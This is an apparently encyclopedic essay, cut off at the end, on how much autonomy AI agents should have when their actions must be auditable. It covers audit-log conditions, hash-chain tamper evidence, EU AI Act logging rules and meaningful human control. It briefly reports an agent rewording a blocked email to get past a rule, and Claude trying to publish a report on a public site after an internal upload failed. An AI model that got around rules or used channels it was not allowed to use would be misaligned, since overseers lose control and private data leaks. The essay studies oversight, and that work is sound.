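# How much independent action automated systems should have when their decisions must be auditable

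## What independent action and auditability mean

Automated systems now drive cars, place trades, renew prescriptions and do office and programming work, often without a person approving each step. Independent action, or autonomy, is what such a system may do without a person making or approving the decision at the time. Auditability means that the system produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence for other people to work out later what it did, whether it followed the rules and who is responsible. Organisations that use these systems usually want both, but more independence often makes auditing harder, and people disagree about how to balance the two.

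*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an office case that illustrates the difficulty. A company runs an AI agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps using tools such as files, browsers, databases or payments. The agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and tries to send it. A rule in the company's software blocks the message. The agent changes the text and tries again, an employee approves the new version, and the email goes out. A day later, the recipient complains that the message revealed something the company should have kept private.

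The disclosure raises three questions: what happened, whether the system followed the rules, and who is accountable. Suppose the company's log, the record its software makes automatically, contains only two entries, the database query and the sent email. Both are accurate, but they don't show whether the agent did a routine job or reworded a forbidden message until it got past the rule. They also don't show that a person approved the email, or what that person had on the screen at the time.

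### Independence as a permission

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement. They treat it as something developers choose, not simply a result of how capable the agent is. By this definition, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has more autonomy than a very capable agent that must consult its user before every action.

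People still use these words loosely. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys the literature, finds no standard definition of "agent", and reports that most evaluations of autonomy rely on tests of capability. But scales of autonomy roughly agree on their end points, which are a system that only makes recommendations and one that acts with no human involvement.

Companies already distinguish between what a system can do and what it is allowed to do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent to an employee who is able to do a task but must still ask first. Zheng, Dong and colleagues work at ExxonMobil and describe two of its systems. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan the whole job from a loose instruction, but a person supervises it and approves the consequential repairs, because a bad repair can corrupt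 data that other systems depend on. The other helps engineers get through about 20,000 field reports a year. It can carry out multi-step tasks under supervision, but the company lets it only advise, because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent source and a wrong choice of equipment is very hard to correct once the equipment is down a well.

Usage data also suggest that how much users permit an agent to do can change separately from its ability. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. For the longest runs, about one in a thousand, the time rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, whereas ability alone should have produced a jump at each one. User behavior seems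 to explain part of the rise. Newer users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. These numbers come from one product in one period, and experienced users may well bring different work to it.

An agent can also have more autonomy in practice than its policy states. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that this happens when people approve the agent's actions as a formality. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests. The company reads this as a sign that many people click by reflex. The figure alone can't establish that, since most of the requests were probably harmless, but it does mean that a recorded approval is weak evidence that someone considered the request. In the email case,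 the staff member may have checked the message against the customer's file or approved it out of habit, and the agent was much more independent if it was habit.

### Being able to check afterwards

Someone is accountable for an action if they can be made to explain it and bear its consequences. Auditing means reconstructing what a system did, checking it against the rules and assigning responsibility. A system is auditable if an auditor can do this. Designers have to build auditability in beforehand, because an auditor cannot recover evidence that nobody captured. Nian and colleagues divide auditability into five conditions, covering the actions themselves, their context, the rules, the chain of responsibility and protection against tampering.

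They also claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is nearly true by definition, because they define accountability as requiring an auditor to determine whether the system complied and who was responsible. The claim looks too strong on the wider meaning of accountability. A law could make the company pay for any disclosure its agent causes, and the customer would need to show little more than that the email came from the agent. The company would bear the consequences even if nobody worked out how the mistake arose. But without that explanation, most of the chance of preventing a repeat would be lost.

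Auditability differs from live monitoring, which means watching a system as it runs and possibly stopping it. The rule that blocked the first draft was a live control, and it worked, but if the software kept no record of the block, an auditor arriving the next day would learn nothing from it. Nian and colleagues note that a monitoring dashboard may display every prompt and tool name but still omit approvals, the kind of data involved, or who made the request. Conversely, a perfect record of the email would not have stopped it from being sent. A checkpoint that inspects each action before it happens can support both monitoring and auditing if it also records what it finds.

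An audit examines a record of actions: tool calls, database queries, file operations, requests to outside services, approvals, and tasks that one agent hands to another. It doesn't require an explanation of what goes on inside the model. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (2026), a research manifesto on software built from agents, calls for a traceable chain from a person's delegation through the agent's plans to its actions. It leaves open which kinds of record would provide this chain without full interpretability, meaning an understanding of the model's internal workings. Business audits of human staff have always worked in a similar way, with auditors examining a clerk's ledger, emails and sign-offs without access to the clerk's mind.

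A log can help an auditor judge even an agent's purpose, such as whether it rewrote a blocked email to comply with a rule or to get round it. If the log holds both drafts and the reason for the block, the auditor can compare them. A second draft without the offending detail suggests that the agent was complying. If the same detail is still there in different words, the agent got round the rule, whatever was happening inside the model. In less clear cases, the agent's written reasoning may help if the log includes it, but that reasoning may not match the process that produced the action.

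### Why the two pull against each other

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) observe in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that a system gains autonomy only when outside direction becomes less frequent or weaker. This makes auditing harder, because a person who approves an action checks it and can also answer questions about it later. Without that approval, the organisation loses both the check and the person who could have answered, so the whole explanation has to be in the record.

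An audit trail has to account for more and more steps per human decision. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. The company suggests that one likely reason is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

Speed makes human review harder. Nian and colleagues put a language model's typical response time at 1 to 30 seconds. At ten seconds a step, a 45-minute run has 270 steps, and a person approving them all in real time would have ten seconds for each. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, lists six products whose agents can start without a person, when an email arrives or a database changes, and then often run with no human involvement.

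Delegation between agents splits up the audit trail. Suppose the email agent had passed the customer lookup to a second agent, which used another company's add-on, and the add-on called an outside service that returned too much data. The log might well show the second agent's call but not who asked for it or how the add-on was chosen. Each company may hold only its own part of the record.

An agent can also take paths that nobody specified, because it chooses its route as it goes. In conventional software, a programmer wrote the possible routes in advance, so an investigator can read the code to see what could have happened. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check stopped it. A record designed around the expected steps could easily have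 lacked a place for this unplanned one.

Keeping everything also creates problems. A log detailed enough to reconstruct the email would probably contain the customer's data, so a leak of the log would expose it, and privacy law may limit how much of the log the company can keep.

### How a record can justify more independence

A good record can also be a reason to let a system do more. The ExxonMobil agent that repairs drilling data is allowed to act under supervision partly because of its controls, which Zheng and colleagues say include an audit trail that nobody can alter and a user identity that follows each request through to the tool. The same system could instead be allowed only to make recommendations. An organisation can start there, watch how the agent performs and improve its means of reversing mistakes. It can then widen the permission, or narrow it again if conditions change,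 but it needs to know what the agent has done to make these decisions.

Something similar happened with Claude Code. By default, it used to ask for approval before each action. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing those requests with an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, in new sessions on its paid individual and team plans. The company justified the change with tests and an analysis of recorded sessions from real use, so its argument for wider permission relied partly on records of how the narrower permission had worked. However, Anthropic was judging its own product, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

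Not every agent comes with records that could support such an argument. Only ten of the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* provide detailed traces of their actions and visible reasoning. Another six show a summary of the reasoning but no detailed trace of tool use. Even with full records, people learn from them only after the event, which is fine when someone can reverse the action but much less so when they cannot. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible, giving the example of sending an email to a customer.

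### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

Asking who answers for a disclosure can mean asking about causal, moral or legal responsibility. Causal responsibility belongs to whatever made the disclosure happen, which might include the agent that wrote the text, the service that returned too much data and the employee who let the message through. Moral responsibility belongs to people who deserve blame, which normally requires that they knew or should have known what was happening and could have acted otherwise. A court, a regulator or a contract assigns legal responsibility, which can fall on a party that did nothing wrong. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm it caused even if it was careful, while under negligence it pays only if someone shows that it was careless.

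Records help most with the causal part of responsibility. The chain that Nian and colleagues want auditors to recover, from user to agent to tool to outside service, is mainly causal. Whether the employee deserves blame depends on what the approval screen displayed and how much time they had to read it, and few logs are likely to capture that. Sometimes the causes are clear but no person seems fairly to blame, a situation philosophers call a responsibility gap.

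### Four views

People who accept all of these distinctions still disagree about what to do. Their positions fall roughly into four groups:

- A system should do alone only what others can afterwards reconstruct and check, and it may do more as its records get better.
- Some decisions should stay with a person however good the record is, because a record cannot undo a harm or supply a judgement that nobody made.
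- Permission should depend on how bad a mistake would be and how easily someone could reverse it, with strict approval and record-keeping where the stakes are high and lighter rules elsewhere.
- Law or contract should settle in advance who pays when something goes wrong, and that party can then decide how much independence to allow and what records to keep.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. Tying a system's independence to its records makes sense only if the records can show what it did and, where it matters, why. Keeping decisions with people protects nobody if they approve whatever they are shown, so it matters how often reviewers catch mistakes. Anyone who wants to assign responsibility in advance needs to know whom courts, regulators and companies have held responsible after past incidents, and whether those held responsible could have prevented the harm. Those who want to match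 independence to risk can draw on existing practice, since the independence allowed to automated systems differs widely across roads, aircraft, markets, medicine and offices.

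## The case for tying independence to the record

One approach is to let a system act alone only as far as people can later reconstruct what it did. The argument for this has two premises. The first, from Nian and colleagues, is that accountability requires auditability. The second is that an organisation should not hand over decisions that nobody will be able to answer for. Nian and colleagues call only for auditable agents and don't discuss how much independence to allow them, but anyone who accepts both premises has a reason to stop an agent from doing alone what people couldn't later reconstruct from its records.

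This test applies to each action separately, and its limits can be lifted as the log improves. The company with the email agent could let it query customer records unattended, provided the log captured every query in full. An employee would still send anything that leaves the company until the log also captured blocked drafts and approvals, at which point the agent could send emails itself. The company can also apply the test before anything goes wrong, because an engineer can check which fields the log keeps without predicting everything the agent will do.

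The idea is older than language-model agents. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously store what the robot sensed and its relevant internal states, so that investigators could work out why an accident happened. In the same year, Joshua Kroll and colleagues considered automated decisions such as the US visa lottery in *Accountable Algorithms*. They argued that publishing the source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that a process was fair. An agency could instead publish a cryptographic commitment to its rule before deciding anything, which would fix the rule without revealing it. The agency could later prove that a decision followed from that rule while still keeping the rule secret. An audit of an agent needs both a record of what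 happened and a way to check it against a rule set beforehand.

### Five conditions for a verdict

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an auditor has to reach and work back to the evidence it requires. They write the verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action, c is the context in which it happened, ν is the finding on whether the action complied with a stated rule, r is the person or component responsible, and σ is whatever protects the supporting record from alteration. Each item has its own condition, and each condition has two measures.

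| Condition | What the auditor has to establish | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the agent did | Share of relevant actions that appear in the log; share of the necessary fields that the log preserves for each of them |
| Lifecycle coverage | What led up to the action, including blocks, retries, approvals and handovers | Share of phases visible in the log; total length of the phases missing from it |
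| Policy checkability | Whether the action broke a rule | Share of rules that the log can settle; delay between a violation and its discovery |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what stood behind the action | Share of actions with a full chain back to whoever started them; average length of the chain an auditor can recover |
| Evidence integrity | Whether the record is trustworthy | Level of protection, from 0 to 3; time needed to verify it |

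In the email case, the run contained at least five relevant actions: the database query, the request to an outside service, the blocked attempt, the approval and the final email. The company's log recorded two of them, so its action coverage was 2/5, or 40%. Suppose an auditor needs five fields to reconstruct an action (the tool, its inputs, its result, the time and the requester), and the log keeps only the tool and the time. The two entries then also have a fidelity of 40%. A log that records every tool call but omits all the inputs and results has perfect coverage, but an auditor can reconstruct almost nothing from it.

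There are two lifecycle measures for a similar reason. A log that misses one phase in ten scores 90% on one of them, whether the missing phase lasted one step or a thousand. An auditor can't tell from either measure whether a phase is missing because it never happened or because the software failed to record it. A missing approval is ambiguous in the same way. Nian and colleagues suggest that software may have to mark the start and end of each phase explicitly, but they leave the problem open.

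A system counts as auditable if it clears a threshold on seven of the ten measures. The other three (the delay in discovery, the average chain length and the verification time) describe an audit's quality or the effort it takes, not whether one is possible. The deployer sets the thresholds, and Nian and colleagues offer no guidance on what they should be. This is a gap for anyone who wants records to determine independence, because whoever sets the thresholds in effect decides how much the agent may do, and a company in a hurry could set them low.

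### One missing field

The most useful result for this view concerns rules that a log cannot settle. Nian and colleagues limit the result to structural rules, such as "No outside email without approval", which software can check mechanically from recorded fields. An auditor who checks a structural rule against a log can find that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the question is undecidable.

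A rule can be settled only if the log preserves every field the rule requires. These fields can come from any step that could bear on the rule, including approval steps, but if even one field is missing from all of those steps, the rule is undecidable.

To check the approval rule, an auditor needs the recipient's address, the time of sending and an approval linked to that message. Suppose the log accurately records the address and time of 50,000 emails but has no field for approvals. An auditor can tell where and when each email was sent, but not whether any outside email complied with the rule, because approved and unapproved emails are logged in the same way. Logging more emails in this format would not help, but adding an approval field would let the auditor check every email sent from then on.

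Nian and colleagues say that this is not a deep result. It is close to a definition, because a required field is one without which nobody can tell whether the rule was broken. It also fits simple rules better than compound ones. If the rule were "no outside email without approval, and never with an attachment", an attachment alone would prove a violation even if the log had no approval field. Still, it gives a company a simple test before deployment, which is to list the fields each rule needs and compare them with the fields in the log. If the company's only other rule banned email to addresses on a blocked list, it could use its log to check one rule out of two. On the view that ties independence to records, the agent should not yet send outside email on its own.

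An approval field is not enough if the wrong software fills it in. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) extends the earlier work, which Zhao co-authored, from single actions to general claims such as "a person approves every external email". To be checkable, such a claim must specify the rule and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and how those records will be used to judge the claim. One proven exception contradicts the claim, while supporting it requires evidence that the records captured every email in the period and that each one complied.

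Zhao illustrates this with a constructed case in which a firm requires a person to approve a permission naming the recipient and the attachment before the agent sends any attachment outside the firm. The agent, the server that issues the permissions, and the gateway that handles all outside mail keep separate records. For one email, all three records agree, so it complied. For another, the agent's log shows that someone clicked to confirm in the chat window, but the server's log, which is complete, contains no matching permission. That email violated the rule even though the agent's log seems to show an approval. For a third, the firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration, so it is impossible to determine whether the email complied.

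No agent ran in this example, so it is not evidence of how often such discrepancies occur. It does show why a company that wants to give an agent more freedom should have a separate system record the approvals. The company could not have answered the question from the agent's settings either, because they showed that the agent could email any address but not what it had sent.

### How a log can reveal tampering

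Every measure in the table depends on nobody having altered the log. The usual protection is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, a tiny change produces a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text that matches a given fingerprint. The software computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry's content and the previous entry's fingerprint (hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)).

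For the email case, a three-entry chain could look like this. The fingerprints are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02, rule blocks first draft | 0000 | a3f1 |
| 2 | 10:04, employee approves second draft | a3f1 | 7c20 |
| 3 | 10:05, agent sends second draft | 7c20 | e95b |

Suppose a manager later changes entry 1 to "agent saves first draft" to hide the block. The new text has a different fingerprint, say 5d08. Entry 2 still contains a3f1, so anyone who recomputes the chain finds a mismatch there. The manager can put 5d08 into entry 2, but that changes entry 2's fingerprint, so entry 3 no longer matches. To hide the change, the manager has to recompute every later entry.

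With a hash chain alone, a manager can rewrite entries and recompute their fingerprints, because anyone can run the hash function. Signatures make this harder. The recording software signs each fingerprint with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A manager without the secret key cannot produce valid signatures for the rewritten entries.

But the company usually holds that key. An insider with access to it can rewrite the whole log and sign it again, and the new version will pass every check. Depositing a copy of the latest fingerprint with an outside party makes the rewrite detectable. If the company deposited e95b at 10:06, the rewritten log will end in a fingerprint that doesn't match it. The outside copy also reveals whether someone has cut off entry 3, which the chain alone would not show because entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. The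 design in *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, also needs an outside copy to detect whether someone with full access has rewritten the entire log. Nian and colleagues' scale of protection runs from no protection (0) through a store that permits only additions (1) and a hash chain (2) to signatures (3). It has no level for an outside copy, so a company could reach the top level and still be able to rewrite its log undetected.

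Where to keep the copy depends on who might dispute the record. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) publish a fingerprint of each batch of entries on a public blockchain, so that two companies in a dispute don't need to have agreed on a trusted keeper in advance. In tests on synthetic agent workloads, their full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and forked history, with no false alarms. They consider storage that nobody can overwrite sufficient for a company's internal audits, and an ordinary timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler where both sides already accept an auditor.

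Even a perfect chain can contain false entries. If the software wrote "employee approves second draft" when the employee never opened it, the chain will preserve that false statement. Li, Li and Li (2026) warn in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* that content from an attacker can distort what an agent's log records. An intruder who takes over the machine can also add false entries that fit the chain, and outside copies protect only what the software wrote before the takeover. Depositing copies more often shortens the period in which an intruder can alter entries unnoticed, but cannot eliminate it.

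A chain also does not reveal an action that the software never logged. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Zhao proposes comparing the agent's log, in both directions, with one that the agent does not write, such as the mail gateway's. An email that appears in the gateway's log but not in the agent's reveals the omission. The comparison would still miss an action that bypassed both systems.

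### How close existing software comes

Nian and colleagues examined how well public agent software meets even the basic requirements. They used an automated scanner to inspect, without running it, the source code of six prominent open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scanner produced 617 security findings and classed 269 as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model.

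These findings measure security, not auditability. Nian and colleagues defend them as a proxy, arguing that a system that doesn't check the inputs to its tools cannot produce trustworthy records of its actions. The link seems weak, since a project could have many security holes and still log everything that came through them, or keep no log despite having no holes. The raw count may also include many false positives. Of the 617 findings in the six projects, 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When Nian and colleagues ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automatic sorting classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions wide privileges.

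A case study from outside that group bears more directly on records. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) analysed ZeroClaw, an open-source agent framework of 200 files and about 136,000 lines of code, and found no structured audit trail of the agent's actions. The framework has a module for human approval, but 16 of the 17 files that refer to approvals are outside it. It also has a standard way to report events, but 68 files bypass it by writing to the log directly. An engineer who wanted every approval in one record would have to change code in many places and could easily miss some. Yu studied only one framework, and the counts are approximate because they come from searching for typical code patterns.

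Better records need not slow an agent much. Nian and colleagues report a test of Aegis, a checking layer between the model's decision to use a tool and the tool itself. Aegis scans the inputs of each call, checks them against the company's rules, and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them. It blocked all 48 attacks in a set chosen by its developers and raised false alarms on 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%).

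On the 45-minute, 270-step run described earlier, the median delay would add up to about two seconds. The false alarms would matter more, because at the same rate about three harmless steps in each run would stop or wait for a person. That would reduce the independence that the record was supposed to justify. The real rate could be higher or lower, since the harmless calls in the test were routine, such as database lookups and file reads.

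This evidence shows that the individual parts can work, but not that anyone has assembled them. The scanner and Aegis both come from Nian and colleagues' own group, and the researchers acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen their case. They have not carried out a complete audit of a deployed system, and they examined no commercial systems. Aegis records which component made a call but only part of the chain of delegation behind it, so a company using it would still fall short on responsibility.

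### Logging duties in European law

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, makes part of this idea a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires such systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring by the provider (the Act's term for the developer) after sale, and monitoring by the deployer during use.

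Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. If someone complains seven months after a decision, the provider and the deployer may therefore both have lawfully deleted the logs.

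None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which the National Law Review says include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duties now begin on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A hiring system that goes on sale in November 2027 might therefore never come under Article 12 if its design stays much the same.

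The Act implements the view only in part. Once the rules apply, a high-risk system that cannot keep logs may not lawfully go on the market, but better logs do not entitle a system to more independence. The Act requires human oversight separately, so good logs do not remove the need for it. An agent that emails customers would probably not count as high-risk.

The duties are also vague about what to log. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, Zhao points out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs of inputs, outputs, tool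 calls and errors do not satisfy the article where people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. Many serious failures in such work come from confusion about who was responsible for what, or from oversight that nobody exercised, and these logs capture neither. Regulators have not yet tested that reading.

### What records cost and who may read them

Critics of extensive record-keeping object that it is expensive, intrusive and commercially risky. Researchers have measured part of the expense, and that part is small. Bindschaedler and colleagues found that their recorder added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. At that rate, protecting 100,000 events takes about 51 megabytes, and publishing the fingerprints on a blockchain cost $2.30. These figures leave out the engineering work and the expense of pooling records from many firms, as in securities markets.

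The log's format also greatly affects how long it takes to search the log after an incident. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared two ways of finding the decisions of safety rules in test logs. With a plain text search, about 13 in every thousand results were relevant, while a query on structured fields returned only relevant results.

Personal data is a harder problem because, under European data-protection law, companies should keep no more of it than they need. Nian and colleagues reply that cost and privacy are reasons to design evidence better rather than abandon it. They suggest recording selectively, encrypting or redacting the contents, and keeping fingerprints instead of full text, but admit they have not shown which of these methods leave enough detail for an audit.

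A company can use the result about missing fields to decide what to leave out of the log as well as what to keep. To show that someone approved every outside email, the log must include the recipient, the times, the approver and a fingerprint of the approved version, but not the text. Leaving out the text makes the log cheaper to keep and more private. But the recipient complained that the email disclosed something it shouldn't have, and nobody can check that without the text. Nian and colleagues' framework does not cover rules of this kind, which depend on meaning.

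*aiAuthZ* offers a partial way round this. The software chains fingerprints of the contents in the log and stores the contents separately in encrypted form. When the retention period ends, it erases the contents, notes the erasure in the log and leaves the chain intact. An auditor can still prove that the system made a decision and what the outcome was, but can no longer read the email. If the recipient has kept a copy, the auditor could check whether it is genuine by comparing its fingerprint with the one in the log. Fingerprints protect short items poorly, though, because anyone can compute the fingerprint of every possible phone number and see which one matches.

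Some business customers require their AI supplier to retain none of their inputs or outputs, and large suppliers offer contracts on those terms. The customer can keep the log instead, while the supplier holds only its fingerprints, which would let the supplier detect later changes without being able to read the contents. European law seems to allow this, since Articles 19 and 26 cover only the logs under each company's control. But the customer may have reason to lose the evidence. If neither company keeps the contents, the fingerprints cannot help anyone reconstruct what happened, and a supporter of tying independence to the record would have to conclude that the agent should do less alone.

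Trade secrets limit what goes into the record. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's written reasoning because, they say, its form varies between models and versions, it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and suppliers may forbid customers to log it. Their recorder stores the action the model proposed, the rules the software applied and what then happened. That is enough for the approval rule, though an auditor who wants to know the agent's purpose has less information. If the secret is the company's own decision rule, the sealed-envelope method of Kroll and colleagues could let the company prove that it followed the rule without publishing it.

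Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event in the record with its own key, so a company can show an auditor three events out of a thousand and keep the rest private. This selective access depends on the company's cooperation. If a court orders the company to hand over the key for a whole batch, the auditor can read everything in that batch. If the company refuses to hand over anything, or has deleted the contents, the published fingerprints prove only that a record once existed.

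Regulators in Europe will be able to overcome such a refusal. Article 21 of the AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a provider of a high-risk system to give a competent authority access to the logs the provider controls when the authority makes a reasoned request. The authority must treat what it learns as confidential, which partly addresses the worry about trade secrets. The article gives no access to the person who received the email, who would have to persuade an authority or a court to ask for the log.

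## The case for keeping some decisions with people

Even if a court gave the recipient of the email the complete log, the disclosure would still have happened. Some people therefore want a person to make certain decisions at the time, however good the record is. Their argument has three premises:

- Nobody can undo some harms, such as a death, a year in prison or the release of a secret.
- A record helps only after the action, which is too late for the first victim.
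- People whose life, liberty or livelihood is at stake have a claim to a decision by someone who can weigh their case and answer for the result.

The first two premises show only that something should check a grave action before it takes effect, and more software could do that checking. In the email case, an automatic rule stopped the first draft and an employee let the second one through. If automated checks caught more mistakes than people do, these premises would support using them instead.

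People would still have a claim to a human decision even if software could judge their cases well. Suppose a welfare office's software stops a woman's benefits because she missed an appointment while she was in hospital. An official could hear her explanation, make an exception and later defend the decision to a judge. Modern software could also read her explanation and might weigh it well, but it could not bear any consequences for a wrong decision, so no one would be accountable to her for it.

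Supporters don't need to reserve many decisions for people, since very few of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample were irreversible. But even an email to a customer counts as irreversible, and few people would want an official to deliberate over each one. The possible harm must also be serious to justify reserving a decision, and someone has to decide which harms are serious enough.

### Risk and the control people hand over

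In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Hugging Face argue more broadly that the risks to people increase as users hand more control to an agent. They sort agents into five levels by how control is divided between the model and people.

| Level | What the model controls | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the program's flow | Everything the program does |
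| Router | Which of several prepared paths the program takes | How each path works |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and with what inputs | Which tools are available |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Nothing |

Mitchell and colleagues considered how the benefits and risks to 14 values change as agents become more autonomous. They found that the risks to privacy, safety and security rise with autonomy, but the benefits to efficiency and helpfulness can rise too. Some risks exist at every level of autonomy because they come from the underlying model, but autonomy can make them worse. For example, a false statement that would be a single bad answer from a simple processor can cause errors in every later step of a multi-step agent's work.

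They see a particular danger at the top level. At the other four levels, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can, for instance, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent at the top level writes and runs its own code, so it can act in ways that developers did not foresee and their guardrails do not cover. Steps that look safe one at a time may also combine to cause harm. Human approval may not prevent this, since a person could reasonably approve each step and still miss the combination.

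One historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations. People then compared the different warning systems and found the error. If the alarm had led to a nuclear exchange, a perfect log of it would have been little use.

Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms. However, they drew on research literature, product marketing, case studies and news reports, and did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm, so the link they make between autonomy and risk is plausible but untested. Even if the link holds, total harm might not rise, because people doing the same work also make mistakes.

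Writing code is also an imperfect sign of how much control people have given up. Programming agents such as Claude Code write and run new code, so they would count as fully autonomous in Mitchell and colleagues' table even if a person approved every command. An agent that sent payments unattended through a fixed tool would be one level lower. Elsewhere, Mitchell and colleagues limit full autonomy to code that goes beyond predefined constraints, which might exclude a programming agent confined to an isolated computer. The possible effect of an action seems a better guide to what should be reserved for people than who wrote the code.

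Their proposal is also milder than a rule that people must make certain decisions themselves. They favour semi-autonomous systems with reliable overrides, clear boundaries and tests that agents stay within them. A person with an override can stop an agent but doesn't necessarily decide anything beforehand. They say people should keep some control over artificial general intelligence too, even if it could help with problems such as hunger and climate change, as its supporters hope.

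### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Campaigners used it to describe the principle that people, not computers, should stay in control of decisions about lethal force and be morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars liked the principle, but it gave engineers little guidance on what to build.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define meaningful human control precisely. They note that someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is present but controls very little. They build on a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the automated system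 as part of that process and derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the facts on which they depend, so that its behaviour changes when those facts change. Software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs illustrates how a system can fail this condition. It gave the right answers, but it relied on the snow behind the wolves, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a weapon that recognised fighters by some accidental feature of its training images could pass its tests and then kill the wrong people.

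The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody has both kinds of understanding, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control even though everyone means well.

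Tracing can fail even when the log is complete. Suppose the company with the email agent improves its log to meet all of Nian and colleagues' conditions. An auditor can now identify the engineer who connected the outside service and the employee who approved the email. The engineer knew the service sometimes returned other customers' data but assumed the employee would check for it. The employee knew checking was part of the job but had never heard of the fault, so no one was in a position to prevent the disclosure. More logging might expose this problem, but to fix it the company would have to tell the employee about the fault or make the engineer responsible for handling it.

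A decision can also meet the tracing condition without being auditable. An officer who understands a weapon, accepts responsibility for using it and then destroys its log would satisfy the condition, although a court might never be able to prove it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing is meant to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, not only to find someone to blame. That takes training and clear duties as well as good software.

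A person can have meaningful control in this sense and still act wrongly, as when a commander deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack. Some critics of autonomous weapons, such as Peter Asaro, argue that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think an earlier decision can be enough, just as drunk drivers are responsible for a crash because they chose to drink. Their account therefore only partly supports people who want a person to make certain decisions on the spot.

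### Weapons and "appropriate" judgement

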